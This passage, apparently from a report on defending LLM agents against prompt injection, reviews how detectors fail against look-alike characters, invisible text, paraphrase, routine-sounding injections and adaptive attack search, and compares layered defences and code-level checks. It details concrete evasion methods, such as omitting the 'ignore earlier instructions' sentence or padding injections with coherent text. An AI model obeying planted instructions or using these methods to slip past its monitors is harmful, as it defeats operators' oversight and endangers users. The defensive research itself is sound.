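An obvious fix is to undo the alterations before the text reaches the detector. Unicode defines a standard form of normalization for this, called NFKC, which replaces variants of a character with the ordinary version. It turns the full-width "Ｈｅｌｌｏ", a style common in East Asian typesetting, into plain "Hello". But it leaves the Cyrillic look-alike unchanged because, as the developer paultendo explains in *confusable llm attack vectors*, the Cyrillic letter is a separate character in Unicode with no mapping to the Latin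 one.

Catching look-alikes requires a separate table. The Unicode Consortium publishes one with about 6,565 characters, but paultendo writes in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that it is meant for detecting look-alikes, not for rewriting text. Replacing every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one would garble ordinary Russian. The bank could use the table to flag words that mix alphabets, or could give the detector a copy of the customer's message with the look-alikes replaced and leave the original unchanged.

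According to Laravel AI Guardrails' *Prompt normalization & confusables*, the software applies NFKC Unicode normalization, removes invisible and control characters, converts Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes to Latin letters, and puts everything in lower case, so that one pattern can match many disguised spellings. Digits that stand in for letters, as in "H3ll0", are harder to handle. The text-cleaning library translit deliberately leaves them alone because converting them would also corrupt quantities and version numbers.

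Removing invisible characters can also damage legitimate text. Some of them join letters in Indic scripts or combine several emoji into one, so removing them may split a family emoji into separate people. Graves therefore recommends removing only the patterns that hidden messages use rather than every zero-width character.

The defence also depends on whether the software cleans only the detector's copy of the text or the model's copy too. If invisible characters break up a visible word, cleaning the detector's copy is enough to reveal the word. But if the attacker has written a whole instruction in invisible characters, cleaning only that copy hides the instruction from the detector while the model still receives it. The guardrail then has to flag the characters or remove them from the model's copy as well. *enclawed*, a security framework for personal AI assistants (Metere, 2026), removes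 zero-width and text-direction characters from the model's copy as well, though Metere does not claim that this is a complete defence.

No amount of character cleaning helps against a well-chosen synonym.

### Training on altered text

Developers can instead train the detector on altered examples. Oblakov and colleagues did this for their own guard, applying eight alterations to both harmful and harmless texts so that it would not learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm. The guard still missed 12.3% of altered harmful requests, compared with 4.1% of clean ones. Its false positive rate rose from 1.6% on clean requests to 13.9% on altered ones, partly because the mix of requests differed. On clean versions of the same harmless requests, the rate was 5.3%, so alteration itself made false positives about 2.6 times as frequent.

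Lowering one error rate on altered text repeatedly raised the other, through six rounds of added data and a change in the training objective. All the experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger one might avoid this trade-off.

Training also generalises unevenly. An earlier version of the guard was trained on a wrong-keyboard alteration that differed from the one in the test by only a few characters, and it missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in the test form. After the developers matched the two and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. Among the alterations not used in training, lower case caused almost no trouble, but the guard missed 30.7% of harmful requests that were rewritten informally. Informal rewriting changes the wording, and there are far more ways to reword a sentence than to disguise its letters.

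High scores on altered text can also be misleading. In *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) trained three small classifiers on sentences that combined look-alikes, invisible characters and other noise. All three were about 99% accurate, but the sentences came from templates, so the test data closely resembled the training data. In the one model they measured, the closest pair of altered and clean texts had embeddings 1.02 apart, while two clean texts were 1.71 apart on average. They interpret this as hidden fragility. It could be, but their software applied the alterations at random, so some "altered" sentences may have changed very little. The closest pair may also be among the few that the classifier got wrong.

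### Decoding before inspection

A guardrail can try to decode encoded text and inspect the result. This is promising because attackers seldom rely on obfuscation alone. Damianakis and Psounis found 252 obfuscated prompts among the benchmark attacks they labelled, and only four of them used no other technique. Decoding will therefore usually reveal something more familiar for the detector to recognise, such as a command to override earlier instructions.

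A guardrail can also flag encoded text without decoding it. *Broken-Token* (2025) does this by calculating the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers have long tokens for common words, so ordinary English has a high average, while a Base64 string breaks into many short tokens. The method takes little compute, but account numbers, program code and languages that the tokenizer covers poorly can also produce short tokens, so an operator would have to check how often it flags them.

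A guardrail can decode only the codes its developer anticipated, but a capable model can learn a new code from an explanation in the prompt. The detector would then have to flag the explanation as suspicious, even though a puzzle or programming exercise might contain much the same words.

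## Attackers who adapt, and the checks that withstand them

In most of the attacks described so far, researchers chose the method before testing began. A real attacker whose first attempt fails can change it and try again. An attack is adaptive when the attacker keeps revising it in response to the defence it faces. Detectors that do well on fixed tests often do badly against adaptive attacks.

### Why fixed tests flatter detectors

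Developers may have trained a detector on the same published attacks that others later use to test it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested guards on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, but from a lower start of 56.2%. The best score on the new prompts was 51.0%. Because there were only 145 new prompts, each guard's score on them has a margin of error of about eight points.

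Young suspects that some of the published prompts were in the guards' training data, but cannot show it. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many of them phrase a harmful request in business or research language. In one, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get into a company's supplier database, and that message alone gives a guard little basis for blocking it. On either explanation, the 91.0% is a poor guide to how well the guard would work against people who write their own prompts.

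### Revising attacks against four detectors

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors against attackers who adapt. The tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent reads messages and calendar entries and can act through tools such as email. The attacker plants text in something the agent will read, and succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. An attack therefore has to both get past the detector and work on the model, unlike in Hackett and colleagues' tests.

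In the automated version, a language model wrote an attempt, received the agent's response along with the detector's score and verdict, and revised the attempt, up to 800 times per scenario. The table shows results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard attack is a single well-known template included with AgentDojo. PIGuard is another BERT-family detector.

| Detector | Standard attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
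|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Some of its resistance probably comes from flagging a lot of text in general. Prompt Guard hardly interfered with the agent's work, but it also did little to stop the attacks.

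The choice of model also mattered. With GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack never worked, even without a detector. The search succeeded 75% of the time both without a detector and with Prompt Guard, while Model Armor reduced this to 56% and PIGuard to 49%. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may resist more injections on their own. But an attacker can also use a newer model to write the attempts.

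Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks, but their figures only partly support the second claim. PIGuard stopped the standard template completely and Protect AI's detector halved its success, but Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced it.

The search used more information than most attackers would have, because someone who plants text in an email to the bank does not see a detector's score. But an attacker can practise on a downloaded copy of Protect AI's or Meta's detector. Practising on the bank's agent is harder, because the attacker may not know its instructions and tools.

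People succeeded with less information. More than 500 entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch what the agent did, but the organisers did not tell them whether a defence was in place. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

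Most individual submissions failed, but Prompt Guard does not seem to have been the reason. Against five of the six models in its challenge, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the detector than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with the detector and 9.3% without it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably comes from practice or from who took part in each challenge.

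### Injections worded as ordinary requests

Many of the successful injections disguised the attacker's task as a routine step, such as recording a change in a log, that the assistant had to finish before answering the user. Unicode normalisation does not change such text, because its characters are already normal. A detector cannot simply learn to flag the wording either, because real office emails contain many similar requests.

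Results in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) show how much a detector can depend on telltale phrases. The researchers planted instructions in the tool outputs of a GPT-4o agent. When the injection included a sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, it succeeded 38.6% of the time without a defence and 0.1% with Prompt Guard 2. Without that sentence, the rates were 34.4% and 33.8%. An attacker could therefore defeat the detector by leaving out the sentence, which raised the success rate by only 4.2 percentage points when there was no defence.

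*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studied this weakness in Protect AI's second detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. The test had 150 injections in emails and tables that told the model to do something harmless but unrequested, such as translate its answer or write it in code. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Protect AI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of the injections, and the smaller one missed 97%. All three missed only 1% to 14% of jailbreaks.

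In a related experiment, harmless-sounding instructions inside documents received average scores of 0.070 from Protect AI's detector, 0.005 from the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.003 from the smaller one. All three are far below 0.5, the threshold Wang and colleagues used for Prompt Guard 2. The miss rates are better evidence, though, because Biswas used much lower thresholds, and two of these averages exceed them.

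The text around an injected instruction can hide it from a detector. Protect AI's detector gave the harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own, 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text, and 0.600 when surrounded by the same amount of meaningless padding. Attackers usually plant injections in documents anyway, so hiding them this way takes no extra work.

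Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. When Biswas reset it so that each detector flagged 1% of the harmless documents, all three missed at least 96% of the injections. Protect AI's detector scored a random injection higher than a random harmless document only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

A general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, did much better as a judge, ranking the injection higher 91% of the time. It still missed 80.5% of the injections at the threshold carried over from ordinary prompts, but an operator could improve on that by choosing a threshold based on its own documents. Adding a sentence addressed to the judge made it miss 31 attacks that it had caught before, out of about 210, and catch only ten that it had missed. The same sentence made the two classifiers in that test rate the text as more suspicious.

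Biswas also had a language model paraphrase 91 injections and kept whichever version each detector scored lowest. The larger Prompt Guard 2 then missed 99% of them, and Protect AI's detector missed 87%. But only 15% got past Prompt Guard 2 and also worked on a small Qwen model, and only 17% did so with Protect AI's detector. Among unaltered injections in a larger set with the same mix of types, the figures were 23% and 29%. Paraphrasing therefore seems not to have helped the attacker, because it weakened the instructions as well as disguising them. The search by Nasr and colleagues is more dangerous because it also judged each attempt by the agent's response.

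### Adding a second detector

An operator might hope that a second detector will catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If the first detector misses 10% of attacks and the second misses half of those, together they miss 5%. If the second misses all of them, the combined miss rate is still 10%, and the second detector adds only cost and false alarms.

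Detectors share errors. The three that Biswas tested come from two companies, and all missed most of the harmless-sounding injections. In Young's test, at least seven of the ten guards failed on the same 291 prompts, about a fifth of the total. An attacker who adapts can look for these shared errors.

Retrying helps an attacker even when errors are independent. An attacker with a 1% chance of getting through on each of 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeed against several guardrails combined, but they give no figures, so it is unclear how much harder the combination made it to find a successful attack.

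The evidence is better for layers that work in different ways. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had a language model try to extract three secrets from a chatbot's system prompt, with ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. An input check that combined pattern rules with a language-model judge failed first, at round 39. Four ways of instructing the chatbot to protect itself lasted between 49 and 277 rounds.

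When the researchers combined all five layers, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something. The worst leak scored 0.10, below the 0.30 assigned to each secret, so the attacker got at most the chatbot's name or a few phrases from its instructions. This suggests layering can help considerably when the layers differ in kind. But this was only one run, and the scoring did not count secrets that the chatbot had encoded or reworded.

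### Looking for holes mathematically

Testing cannot show that a detector will stop the next attack, however many it has already stopped. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove something about a whole region of harmful texts at once. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each one turns a text into a list of numbers *x* and calculates a score, σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is an increasing function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

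The researchers took the lists for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, using the lowest value *l* and the highest value *u* that occurred at each position *i* in the list. (They first rotated the axes so that the box would fit more tightly.) Because σ always rises, the lowest score anywhere in the box is

σ(Σ min(*wᵢlᵢ*, *wᵢuᵢ*) + *b*).

If this is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. It was below the threshold for all three classifiers, and smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts failed too.

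The unsafe points may not correspond to real texts. The lowest-scoring point combines the worst value at every position, and perhaps no text produces that combination. There is also no way to turn the point back into words. GPT-2's box also contained many harmless texts, which a good classifier should score low.

The classifiers do miss some toxic texts. Several of those used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold in the study. The researchers found these misses just by running the classifiers on the texts. Any box that contains a missed text must fail the test, so the proof adds little to ordinary testing here. It would be more useful for a classifier that passed, but only for texts inside the box.

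### Filters that remove injections

Two defences delete the injected text so that the agent can carry on with the user's task. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general language model to detect and extract any injection in retrieved text. Ordinary code then removes the extracted words. With GPT-4.1 as the filter, the success rate of four standard attacks on AgentDojo fell from 54.53% to zero. An adaptive attack succeeded 0.34% of the time.

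That attack was much weaker than the search by Nasr and colleagues, who did not test PromptArmor. Shi and colleagues used an automated program to develop general templates, meant to work across many tasks, and kept the best five, whereas Nasr and colleagues revised the attack separately for each scenario. Against agents with no defence, the five templates succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 70% for templates developed against such agents. PromptArmor also detected about 98% of the text the adaptive attack planted, so the program never found a reliable way past it. The 0.34% result shows that PromptArmor withstands general templates, but a tailored attack could do far better.

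DataFilter is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that Wang and colleagues trained to copy a document while leaving out any injected instructions. It also receives the user's request, so it can check whether an instruction belongs to the task. Across three benchmarks, it reduced the average attack success rate from over 40% to 2.2% and lowered the agent's usefulness by about one percentage point. With their re-creation of PromptArmor, attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time on average, and one fixed attack succeeded 11.2% of the time.

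The 2.2% also comes from fixed templates. Wang and colleagues left out attacks that a program optimises against the defence, and they concede that the most advanced of these break all existing defences. Giving a filter the user's request is a sensible defence against plainly worded injections, but an attacker can word the injection to fit the request. If a customer asks an agent to pay an invoice, a planted note about the supplier's new account number looks relevant.

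A developer can also keep retraining the detector as the attacks change. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that collects, combines and refines jailbreak methods. This attacker evaded YuFeng-XGuard nearly 100% of the time, while Oblakov and colleagues' fixed alterations got past a guard also called YuFeng-XGuard only 21% of the time.

Qi and colleagues then trained a guard on the attacks as they developed, along with harmless requests disguised in the same ways. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine published benchmarks and passed nearly all the harmless ones on standard tests. Training this way is more promising than using a fixed collection of attacks, but an attacker who starts work after the training has finished may get past the guard much more often than the benchmark prompts did.

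### Checks in ordinary code

One defence in the study by Deep and colleagues was application code that searched each reply for text from the system prompt and blocked the reply if it found any. There were no leaks in 15,000 attacks on this filter alone, or in another 15,000 with the other defences added.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because both the filter and the program that counted leaks looked for exact text. The filter was therefore almost certain to block any reply that would have counted as a leak. A reply that gave a secret in Base64, or spelled it out letter by letter, would have passed the filter without being counted. The attacker built on its highest-scoring attempts, so it had no reason to pursue such replies, which would have scored zero. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, acknowledge that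 encoded and reworded leaks can get through.

Even so, the filter has an advantage over a detector that judges harm, because the operator knows the secrets in advance and the code only has to check whether a reply contains one. As with Guardrails AI's exact validators, an attacker's wording cannot change how the code compares text. Nobody can write a complete list of harmful replies, because whether an explanation of how a lock works is harmful depends on who wants it and why. Finding every possible hint at a secret is nearly as open-ended, so it is better to keep secrets out of the prompt. Deep and colleagues recommend storing them in a separate service that the model can call, since a model cannot reveal a password it never received.

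Developers can limit an agent's actions in a similar way. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would certainly have failed in most of the scenarios. A planted instruction cannot add a step to a plan that is already final. But such an agent cannot do the many tasks that depend on what it reads along the way.

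Tool Filter is a simple defence of this type, in which the agent chooses the tools it needs before reading anything else. Shi and colleagues found that it reduced the attack success rate to 0.79%, but the agent completed only 18.80% of its tasks under attack, compared with 64.27% without a defence. In tests by Wang and colleagues, up to 6.9% of attacks still succeeded. An attacker can still misuse a tool that the user's task requires. For example, if a customer asks the bank's agent to make a payment, an attacker can try to change the recipient by planting a note.

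The bank could handle that case by having its payment code reject payments to any account the customer has not already approved. This check would not depend on detecting injections. It would also block the customer's first payment to a new plumber until the customer approved the account somewhere the agent could not approve it.
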